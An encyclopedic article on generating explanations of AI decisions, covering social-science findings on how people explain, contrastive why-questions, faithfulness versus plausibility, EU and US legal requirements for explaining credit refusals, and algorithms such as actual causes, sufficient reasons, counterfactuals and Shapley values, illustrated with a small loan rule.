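# Generating explanations of AI decisions: the algorithms, and how they compare with the way people explain

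## What it means to generate an explanation of a decision

Explanation generation is the task of answering someone who asks why an artificial intelligence (AI) system decided as it did. The field that studies it is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). It dates back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that drew conclusions from hand-written if-then rules and could print the rules they had used. Interest then slowed for some decades and returned in the 2010s with models that learn from data and have no such rules to print. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2018) attributes the revival to evidence that people were not using AI applications because of ethical concerns or distrust.

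The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has also ruled on what counts as an explanation. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because they had failed an automated credit check. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for such a check must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be.

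Most of the vocabulary comes from Miller's survey. A *decision* is any output of an AI system, such as an image label, an action for a robot or a loan refusal. The *explainer* gives the explanation and the *explainee* receives it. The explainer may be the system that made the decision or a different one. An *explanation* is an answer to a why-question. Miller is interested in everyday questions about why a particular thing happened, and much less in the general laws that scientists look for.

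### A small loan decision

Suppose a bank decides on loans by a rule with four inputs. The rule approves an application if the payment history is clean and, in addition, either the income is high or the applicant has both low debt and long employment:

*approve if: clean history AND (high income OR (low debt AND long employment))*

One applicant has low income, high debt, a clean history and long employment. The clean history meets the first condition. The second condition requires either high income or both low debt and long employment. The applicant has long employment but neither high income nor low debt, so the bank refuses the application. The four yes-or-no inputs have sixteen possible combinations, five of which lead to approval.

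Real credit models use far more inputs than this small rule and rarely fit on one line. But anyone can check by hand whether an explanation of the small rule is true.

### Finding the causes and conveying them

Psychologists have long noted that "explanation" refers to both a process and a product. Miller divides the process in two. In the *cognitive process*, the explainer works out what caused the event and selects some of those causes as the explanation. The *product* is the resulting answer. In the *social process*, the explainer passes knowledge to the explainee, usually through an exchange, so that the explainee knows enough to understand the causes.

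The walk through the loan rule above covers only attribution, social scientists' term for the first half of the cognitive process. Miller insists that attribution is not yet explanation. A program that displays a chain of causes leaves people to build an explanation from it themselves, and many will not manage to. If the bank sent the applicant the rule and the four inputs, the information would be true, but the applicant would still have to work out that the clean history was never an obstacle and that lower debt alone would have been enough. The CJEU's remark about handing over an algorithm is based on much the same observation.

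Some definitions in the XAI literature stop at attribution. One defines an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to a decision. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls this too narrow, because people often want to know more about the system's knowledge at the time of the decision. In *GFGE*, a proposed framework for describing explanation methods, Zhong (2026) distinguishes between running a procedure that extracts evidence from a model, which is a computation, and whether anybody understood the result, which has to be investigated.

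Miller also holds that attribution is in many cases the easiest part of the problem, since the causes are well understood, formalised and accessible in the underlying model. How hard attribution is depends heavily on the kind of system that made the decision. Miller's claim is true of the loan rule and the old expert systems, but much less true of a large neural network, where every number that went into the output is on record but few of them mean anything to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, starts from nearly the opposite premise to Miller's, that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers have to judge explanations by indirect measures, which can disagree.

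### A readable model and an explained decision

There are two ways to help people understand what an AI system does, and Miller expects many systems to use both. A designer can make the system consider, while it is deciding, how well a person could understand the decision. Alternatively, the system can decide without this constraint, and an explainer can then account for the decision in words or pictures. Miller calls the first approach *interpretability* or *explainability*, and the second *explanation*.

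Other writers use the words differently, and Zhong finds no consensus. Some hold that a transparent model explains its outputs by default, others that explainable models are always interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and a third group uses the two terms interchangeably. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) makes a common distinction. It calls a model interpretable if a person can understand it from its structure, without further aids, and uses explainability for methods that make a specific decision understandable for a particular purpose. The labels matter less than the difference between simplifying a model and explaining a decision it has made.

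Many XAI methods explain an opaque model by fitting a second, simpler model to its behaviour. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that if the second model matches the first completely, the first was no longer opaque and did not need to be explained this way, and if it does not match, the explanation is wrong about the model somewhere. This criticism is strong against a simple model offered as a stand-in for a whole complex one, but weaker against an explanation of a single decision. For example, "Your income was low, and your high debt made it unlikely that you would qualify another way" is exactly right about one refusal and does not cover other applications.

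Even when a model is readable, people may still want its decisions explained. The loan rule fits on one line, but the applicant may still reasonably ask why the bank said no. Miller suggests that even models considered readable, such as decision trees, could benefit from a separate model used only for explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" need checking. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words of its input more weight than others. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

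A *justification* argues that a decision was good and need not describe how the system reached it. The bank could justify its refusal by pointing out that borrowers with high debt often default. Even if that is true, the applicant would learn nothing about the rule the system used.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the decision. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "We refused because you have applied for several other loans recently." Most people would accept that, since it sounds like something a lender worries about. But the rule has no input for other applications, so the explanation is plausible but not faithful. If the bank instead writes, "Your long employment made no difference to the outcome," the explanation is faithful, because with low income and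 high debt the rule refuses at any length of employment. But it sounds like a mistake to an applicant who assumes that a steady job helps a borrower.

Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often conflate the two properties or don't say which one they are testing. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. The worst case may be that the judge mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's actual reasoning. That would presumably be worse than if the explanation convinced nobody.

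An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which a system highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove its answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own performance improves, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their success in using it can establish that it is faithful. They also doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, since explanations simplify and so lose information. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. For the loan rule, we can still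 say whether an explanation is faithful with a yes or no, but for larger models we usually can't.

Researchers differ on whether a designer should ever aim for plausibility. Miller grants that when the goal is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better, if it leads the person to act in some positive way. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because an explainer that gains by persuading no longer shares the interest of an explainee who wants to understand. The second view looks stronger in the loan case, because an applicant who believes the story about other loan applications will stop applying elsewhere, leave the debt unchanged, and get the same refusal next year.

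### What people expect of an explanation

Miller reviewed more than 250 social science publications and identified four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know.

- Explanations are contrastive, in that people ask why one thing happened rather than some other thing they had in mind, even if they leave the other thing unsaid.
- People select: out of a possibly endless number of causes they give one or two as *the* explanation, and certain biases guide the choice.
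- Explanations are social, a transfer of knowledge in which the explainer goes by what he or she thinks the explainee already believes.
- Explanations cite causes, and a probability or a statistical pattern satisfies people poorly unless a cause of the pattern comes with it.

The last of these is perhaps the least obvious. Miller illustrates it with a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50% would not satisfy her. Explaining why most of them did would be better, and explaining what went wrong in her own paper would be better still. A bank that tells an applicant "most applicants like you fail" is giving the first kind of answer. Miller accepts that likelihood matters, because an explanation should be true, but he argues that the most likely cause is often not the best one to give.

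These findings come from research on how people explain things to each other. Whether machines should follow them is a separate question, but they have influenced design. For example, *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) cites all four as requirements for explanations and presents a tool designed to meet them, which tells users why their preferred solution to an optimisation problem is worse than the computed one.

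Miller argued that most researchers in his own field relied on their intuitions about what a good explanation is. He had made the same criticism the year before in *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017). That paper's title borrows from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, in which the software designer Alan Cooper blamed bad software on programmers who design for themselves. Miller and his colleagues saw the same problem in XAI, where the people who understand a model best were deciding what would count as a good explanation of it, even though they are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

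To support this claim, Miller and colleagues surveyed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers they judged on topic, 11 cited no behavioural research on how people explain, and one based its algorithm on such research. Four evaluated their explanations with data from human behaviour. Miller and colleagues call the survey only illustrative and note that a low score does not mean poor work, since one of the papers that did not draw on the social sciences reported a series of its own experiments with people.

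*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger count. Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI found in a database of scientific literature, 128, or 0.7%, had demonstrably tested their explanations on people. This figure is better treated as a minimum, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract and missed user studies that weren't mentioned there. Suh and colleagues also report an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that only about one in five had evaluated with users.

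### The steps of the task

Two older accounts suggest how to divide up the work. According to Miller, David Leake, who studied programs that infer the causes of what they observe, named three jobs for such a program: decide what needs explaining, generate candidate explanations, and evaluate which is best. The psychologist Denis Hilton described two stages, in which the explainer first diagnoses the cause and then conveys it to someone. Combining these accounts and adding a final check gives the following order, though in a real conversation an answer often raises a new question and the explainer starts again.

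1. *Establish what is being asked.* The applicant may want to know why the bank refused rather than approved, or why it refused this application and approved a colleague's. The answers can differ.
2. *Find what produced the decision.* For the loan rule this takes a minute with a pencil. For a trained network or a language model it is a research problem.
3. *Choose which causes to mention.* Low income and high debt both stood in the way, and changing either would have been enough. The bank might mention only the debt, if that is what the applicant can do something about.
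4. *Fit the answer to the listener.* An applicant who thinks long employment guarantees a loan needs to hear that it counts only alongside low debt. One who already knows the rule does not.
5. *Test the explanation.* One test compares it with the rule, to see whether it is true. Another asks the applicant to predict what the bank would decide if the debt were low and everything else stayed the same.

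## Establishing what is being asked

When a loan applicant asks a bank "Why did you refuse me?", the question is too ambiguous for an algorithm to answer. The applicant may want to know which of their data the bank used, what they would have to change to get the loan, why a colleague on the same salary got one, or why the bank cares about debt at all. These questions have different answers, so a system that generates an explanation before establishing which one the applicant means can be accurate but unhelpful.

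According to Miller, the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger analysed a why-question as a yes-or-no question with the word "why" in front. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" assumes that the answer to "Did you refuse me?" is yes. An explainer should check this assumption first, because people sometimes ask why something happened when it did not.

### What, how and why

Miller sorts explanatory questions into three classes according to the reasoning needed to answer them. He bases the scheme on the "ladder of causation" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie.

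- *What-questions* need associative reasoning, which means working out from the things one has observed what else happened. Someone who knows only that the bank refused an applicant with a clean history and long employment can work out that the applicant had low income and high debt, because the rule approves every other combination.
- *How-questions* need interventionist reasoning: change something and see whether the outcome still follows. If we set the debt to low and run the loan rule again, it approves. If we set the employment to short instead, it still refuses. Miller puts what-if questions in this class too.
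- *Why-questions* need counterfactual reasoning, in which the explainer undoes something that did happen in this case and simulates what would have happened instead. Miller considers these the hardest, since they also draw on the other two kinds of reasoning.

For the loan rule, how-questions and why-questions require the same calculation, because we know all four inputs and nothing is left to chance. But if the bank also refused one application in fifty at random, a new applicant with low debt, a clean history and long employment would have a 98% chance of approval. Our applicant wants to know whether *they* would have got the loan with low debt, which depends on whether the random draw had selected their application for refusal.

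The word "why" is also ambiguous between two questions that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, calls "how come?" and "what for?". Physics explains why planets are spherical, since they are not round for any purpose. Ball bearings are spherical because designers made them that way for a reason. For the loan, the answer to "how come?" is the rule and the applicant's data, while the answer to "what for?" is a justification, namely that the people who wrote the rule wanted to avoid lending to borrowers who default.

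### Fact and foil

Even an applicant who clearly means "how come?" hasn't said which alternative they have in mind. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The person asking may wonder why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door for her. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain that equally well.

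Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, made such alternatives part of the definition of a why-question in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account, a why-question has a topic, which is what happened, a contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer. Dennett's distinction belongs under the relevance relation. An explainer therefore needs all three before it can compute an answer, but "Why did you refuse me?" specifies only the topic.

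Peter Lipton, another philosopher, called the thing that happened (P) the *fact* and the alternative (Q) the *foil*. According to his *difference condition*, a good answer to why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. A corresponding event is one that would have had the same relation to Q as the cited cause has to P.

Suppose two of the refused applicant's colleagues, Ana and Ben, got loans. Ana has low income, low debt, a clean history and long employment. If the applicant asks why the bank refused them rather than Ana, low income fails the condition because Ana has it too, even though it was a cause of the refusal. High debt passes because it was a cause of the refusal and Ana doesn't have it. Ben has high income, high debt, a clean history and short employment. If the applicant asks about Ben instead, high debt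 fails because Ben has it too, and low income passes because he doesn't. The applicant and Ben also differ in employment, but that difference doesn't explain the refusal, because the applicant's long employment did not cause it.

Denis Hilton similarly argued that people explain why a puzzling event occurred in one case and not in a contrasting one. Miller connects this with evidence that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. If the applicant expected approval and got a refusal, the refusal is the fact and the approval is the foil.

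Foils also differ in what they hold constant. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber separate contrasts within one object, between two objects, and within one object over time. The applicant could ask why the bank refused them rather than approving them, why it refused them and approved Ana, or why it refused them this year after approving them last year. If their debt was low last year and nothing else has changed, the answer to the last question is that their debt went up.

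### The spider, the beetle and the octopus

Miller illustrates changing foils with an imaginary system that labels images of arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders. It chooses each label using the features in this table.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
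| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why the system labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle. The system answers that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. It could also have mentioned the eyes or the wings, but one difference is enough. The user then asks why it inferred eight legs instead of six, and the system highlights the legs it counted in the image. The second question is about the leg count, which was the explanation given for the first.

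Then the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the system did not choose that label. The number of legs no longer separates the fact from the foil. The system replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. "Octopus" was never a possible output, so no feature of the image could explain why the system did not choose it, and the explanation has to come from the system's purpose. The same applies when an applicant asks why the bank's rule did not pass their case to a loan officer, since the rule can only approve or refuse.

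A fly is a clearer example than Miller's spider. In the table, a fly differs from a beetle only in having five eyes instead of two. It differs from a bee in having two wings instead of four and no stinger. So "It has five eyes" is the only correct answer to "Why a fly rather than a beetle?", but it doesn't answer "Why a fly rather than a bee?", because bees also have five eyes.

A foil also generally makes a question easier to answer, Lipton argued, because the explainer needs only what differs between the two cases and can ignore the causes they share. Miller complains that most AI systems that accept contrastive questions don't take advantage of this. They produce one complete explanation for the fact and another for the foil, and leave the user to find the difference.

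### Foils and counterfactuals

Miller distinguishes between a foil and a counterfactual about causes. A foil is an alternative to the *outcome*, as in "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" With a counterfactual about causes, we suppose that one of the *causes* had been absent and work out which outcome would have followed, as in "Would you have approved me if my debt had been low?" The two questions sound similar, and some writers use "counterfactual" for the alternative in both.

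When the applicant is compared with Ana, the contrastive answer is that the applicant's debt was high and Ana's was low, and both are facts. If the applicant instead asks what would have got them the loan, there are two answers, low debt or high income, although income played no part in the comparison. The answer to a counterfactual question can also be true without explaining the refusal. For example, the bank would still have refused the applicant if they had been in their job for only a month.

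Counterfactuals are still a way of finding the causes that a contrastive answer cites, and people seem to use them this way. In an experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants two colliding balls, one of which then went through a gate or missed it. Eye tracking showed that when participants judged what would have happened without the collision, they looked along the path that this ball would have taken.

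### When nobody states the foil

People often ask only "Why X?" and leave the foil out. According to Miller, most writers think listeners are good at working it out from wording and tone. A program has less information to work from. It can ask for the foil, guess it, or try to cover everything.

Asking people which foil they have in mind is the safest method. Their answer also points to the part of the system they do not understand. But asking adds a turn to the conversation, and it only works if there is a conversation. A bank that sends a single letter cannot ask whether the applicant is comparing themselves with somebody else, as a chatbot could.

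If the explainer has to guess the foil, the best clue is what the person probably expected. Hardly anyone applies for a loan expecting a refusal, so "rather than approve me" is a reasonable default. Lipton noted that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. Miller suggests that people may use this similarity to work out which foil someone means, and mentions eye gaze and gestures as other possible clues. For an agent with explicit goals, an algorithm can compute which foils were possible, which narrows the choice. A wrong guess can be harmful if nobody notices it. If an applicant who was thinking of Ana reads "with a high income we would have approved you", the statement is true but doesn't explain why Ana got the loan on a low income. The bank can easily reduce this risk by including its guess in the answer,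 as in "We refused your application rather than approving it because..."

The explainer could also avoid guessing by treating "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?". Lipton showed that this obvious solution simplifies nothing, because answering the new question means giving all the causes of P. For the loan rule, that means two causes, low income and high debt, which would be acceptable to the applicant. For a credit model with hundreds of inputs, the answer would be far too long. The explainer could compromise by answering for a short list of likely foils, but the reader must then find the answer that applies to them.

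### Which questions people ask

Miller offers limited direct evidence about users of computer systems. He cites Lim and Dey, who studied users of context-aware applications (programs that react to circumstances such as the user's location) and found that "Why not...?" was a common question. This supports building systems that can answer contrastive questions, but it does not establish that other questions are rare, or that people ask the same kinds of questions about a loan decision as they do when a phone does something unexpected.

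Miller goes further and writes that people request *only* contrastive explanations. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, arguing that some people who ask why an object has a property have no foil in mind and want to follow an unbroken chain of causes over time. They think people ask such plain questions mostly out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and ask contrastive ones when something has surprised them. Miller's own imaginary user seems to have no foil in mind when asking how the system knows that spiders have eight legs.

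It seems that contrastive why-questions are common, especially after a surprise, but that some people want the whole account. Adding "rather than not-P" makes any why-question contrastive, but Lipton showed that this foil rules out none of the causes, so it doesn't help an explainer.

A person who wants to check a decision may need more than a single difference between a fact and a foil. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a Viennese court asked an expert what the credit agency had to give the customer. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The list also included other scores calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

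### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The CJEU held that this is a genuine right to an explanation, because the GDPR also lets people contest such a decision, and they cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as its standard. It ruled out both the bare algorithm and a description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated.

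The customer's question was contrastive. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent her indicated very good credit standing, yet the mobile operator had turned her down for poor credit. The Court held that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. It also accepted a counterfactual answer, about how far different data would have changed the result, but did not require one in every case.

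This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An earlier CJEU judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), widened its scope. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

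Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the cases in which a person makes the final decision. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, requires whoever uses a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the system's output, but it can be made by a person, such as a loan officer who follows a computer's recommendation. It must also significantly affect the person it concerns, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation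 under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision, which is the purpose the CJEU found in the GDPR.

It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gives the date as 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the classification rules and main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply yet. The EU also exempted high-risk systems already on the market before the new date, unless their design changes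 significantly afterwards, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged may therefore have no duty to its customers under Article 86 even in 2028.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse-action notice*. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender may not simply write that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. In practice, lenders choose from standard reasons, such as card balances too high for the credit limits, and generally list no more than four.

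If each of these rules applied to the small loan decision, the bank could meet them with answers like the following.

| Rule | Question it answers | Possible answer to the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: procedure and principles | How did you decide, and from which data? | "We looked at your payment history, income, debt and employment. We require a clean history, plus either high income or both low debt and long employment." |
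| GDPR: effect of different data | What if my data had been different? | "With low debt or a high income, we would have approved you." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What did the AI system do, and what mattered most? | "The system recommended refusal and a loan officer agreed. The main elements were your low income and high debt." |
| US adverse-action notice | Why did you refuse rather than approve? | "Your income is too low. Your debt is too high." |

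The American answer is true, but it does not show how the two reasons combine. The applicant could easily conclude that they must both earn more and owe less, when either would be enough. The counterfactual answer under the GDPR prevents that misunderstanding, but on its own it leaves out that the bank also looked at payment history and employment.

None of these answers explains why Ana got the loan. To explain that, the bank would have to reveal her debt, which is personal data. If a company believes that an explanation under the GDPR contains protected data about other people, the CJEU requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the applicant's rights against theirs and decides how much the applicant may see.

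## Computing which inputs produced a classifier's decision

Once the bank knows that the applicant is asking why it refused the application rather than approving it, it has to find out which of the four inputs produced the refusal. A program that sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse", is a *classifier*. Researchers can trace its decisions back to its inputs by looking for actual causes, sufficient reasons, counterfactual explanations or feature attributions. For the loan refusal, all of these except feature attributions identify only income and debt.

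### Actual causes

Lawyers use a *but-for test*, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. To apply the test to the refusal, we change one input at a time and run the rule again. If we change income to high or debt to low, either change alone makes the rule approve. If we change the history to bad or the employment to short, it still refuses. So low income and high debt each caused the refusal, and the clean history and long employment did not.

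The test fails when there is a backup cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) repeats a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Most people would say that she broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown hers.

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. It starts from a *structural model*, which lists variables and gives equations for their values. For the loan, the variables are the four inputs and the decision, and the rule is the equation for the decision. In Halpern's 2015 version, a set of one or more facts is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

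- AC1: the facts and the outcome all really occurred.
- AC2: with some other values for the variables in the set, the outcome would not have occurred. When checking this, we may hold any other variables at the values they really had.
- AC3: the set is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Low income and high debt each meet all three conditions. Together they do not count as a further cause, because AC3 excludes sets with unnecessary members. Long employment fails AC2, because changing the length of employment would not change this applicant's refusal.

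The definition becomes more useful with a second applicant, Carla, who has a bad history, low income, high debt and long employment. No single change would get her the loan, so no single feature passes the but-for test. Under the 2015 definition, the decision has two causes, each a pair of features. One is her bad history and low income, and the other is her bad history and high debt. The 2001 definition also lets us set other variables to values they did not have, and it counts her history, income and debt each as a cause. Halpern considers the newer definition better in one respect, which is that it separates outcomes that needed several conditions from outcomes that any one of them would have produced.

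Now suppose the bank's program checks the history first and stops if it is bad. We add a variable for "failed the income and debt check". Its value for Carla is "no", because the program never ran that check. If we hold it at "no", as AC2 permits, and make her history clean, the program approves. So her bad history alone caused the refusal, even though she would have failed the second check had she reached it. Similarly, Suzy's rock alone broke the bottle, even though Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The program that stops early gives the same decision as the original rule on all sixteen combinations of inputs, so a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot find this difference in causes.

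If the inputs determine the decision directly, with no intermediate steps, its actual causes are the minimal sets of inputs that could have changed it. Testing one yes-or-no input then takes one extra run of the model. With intermediate steps, the test also requires choosing which variables to hold fixed, and the number of choices doubles with each new variable. Halpern proves that, under his new definition, deciding whether a single fact is a cause is *NP-complete*, which means it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case. The problem is harder still under his 2001 definition with Pearl. He does not claim that his new definition is the right one, and says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is.

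### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs that fixes the decision whatever values the other inputs take, and that would no longer do so if any input were removed from the set. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the rule, a set S fixes the decision when *f(z) = f(x)* for all possible data *z* that match *x* on the inputs in S.

To find a sufficient reason, a program starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to release them one at a time.

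1. Release the history. With low income and high debt, the rule refuses whether the history is clean or bad, so the history can stay out.
2. Release the employment as well. The rule still refuses in every case, so employment can stay out too.
3. Release the income. Somebody with high debt, high income and a clean history would get the loan, so the income has to go back in.
4. Release the debt. Somebody with low income, low debt, a clean history and long employment would get the loan, so the debt has to go back in.

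The remaining set is {low income, high debt}. The program needs only one check per input, but each check covers every combination of values for the released inputs, which is at most eight cases for the loan rule. For larger models, the program uses a solver to do the check. For neural networks, the solver is a *verifier*, which searches for a proof that the network's decision stays the same throughout a region of inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes this use of verifiers and limits the region to inputs close to the original.

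The order of the checks can affect the answer. Carla has two sufficient reasons, {bad history} and {low income, high debt}. If the program tries to release her history first, it returns the pair. If it tries her income first, it returns the history alone. Neither set would still be sufficient if a member were removed, but {bad history} is the smallest sufficient set.

A *minimal decision-changing set* is a set of inputs, none of them unnecessary, that would change the decision if given suitable new values. A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal decision-changing sets, and vice versa.

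| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Minimal decision-changing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | {income, debt} | {income}, {debt} |
| Carla | {history}, {income, debt} | {history, income}, {history, debt} |

For Carla, {history} hits both sets on the right because each contains history. {Income, debt} also hits both, because one set contains income and the other contains debt.

If a sufficient reason shared no input with some decision-changing set, we could change the decision without changing any input in the sufficient reason, so it would not be sufficient. Every sufficient reason therefore shares an input with every decision-changing set. Conversely, if a set of inputs shares an input with every decision-changing set, the inputs outside it do not contain a decision-changing set, so changing them cannot alter the decision, and the set is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues derive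 the result from work Raymond Reiter did in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

The theorem lets us find a smallest sufficient reason by collecting decision-changing sets and then computing a hitting set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this is often faster than searching for the reason directly. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, but modern solvers can often do it. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), the theorem also implies that an input belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal decision-changing set. The refused applicant's history and employment belong to neither kind of set.

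### Searching for counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

*minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)*

Here *x′* is the altered input and *d* measures the distance between two inputs. For yes-or-no inputs, the simplest choice is the *Hamming distance*, which counts how many inputs differ. Four possible applications are at distance one from the refused one. The rule approves the one with high income and the one with low debt, and refuses the other two. So the bank can say, "With a high income, or with low debt, we would have approved you."

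Which counterfactual is closest depends on the distance measure. If the bank treats moving from low to high income as three times as large a change as paying off the debt, only the low-debt counterfactual remains closest. Someone has to decide how to compare such changes, because the model does not determine this.

A program cannot try every alternative when there are many inputs, or when an input such as income in euros can take many values. A common approach, published by Wachter and colleagues in 2018, combines the distance from the original input and a penalty for missing the desired output into one quantity, then reduces it step by step. Other methods sample altered inputs at growing distances or search for several different counterfactuals at once. These methods usually return one altered application, without stating which of its other details matter.

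Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add that missing information. Their worked example has the same form as the loan rule for an applicant with a clean history. Applied to the refused applicant, their method gives two counterfactuals:

- with low debt the rule approves, provided that the history stays clean and the employment stays long, whatever the income is;
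- with high income the rule approves, provided that the history stays clean, whatever the debt and employment are.

This is more useful than "with low debt we would have approved you", because an applicant who paid off the debt but changed jobs in the meantime would be refused again if their income was still low.

The algorithm starts with any set of input values that gets a different decision and restores the original values one at a time, wherever a different decision remains possible. This produces a minimal decision-changing set, along with altered values that show how to change the decision. The algorithm then finds a sufficient reason for the new decision on the altered values. The unchanged inputs in that sufficient reason are the ones that must stay as they are.

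Ignatiev and colleagues tested this method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) and small neural networks. It finished every time, taking on average 2.1 seconds for the ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks. Listing every closest counterfactual was much slower. Even for the ensembles, the listing was unfinished after five minutes for 428 predictions, and one prediction for which it did finish had 17,697 closest counterfactuals. On average the new method changed about two inputs of an ensemble, compared with about 21 for Wachter's method. Counting changed inputs favours the new method, however, because a search that minimises the total size of the changes may make many small ones.

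### Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input a number measuring how much it influenced the decision. The best-known kind uses *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Programmers usually call the method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

Suppose the bank knows nothing about an applicant and treats all sixteen combinations of inputs as equally likely, which is called a uniform background distribution. The rule approves five of the sixteen, so the chance of approval is 5/16, or 0.3125. Once the bank knows all four of the refused applicant's inputs, the chance is zero. Shapley values divide this drop of 0.3125 among the inputs.

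Let *v(S)* be the chance of approval once the bank knows only the inputs in the set S. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, give the standard formula for input *i* out of *n*:

*φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]*

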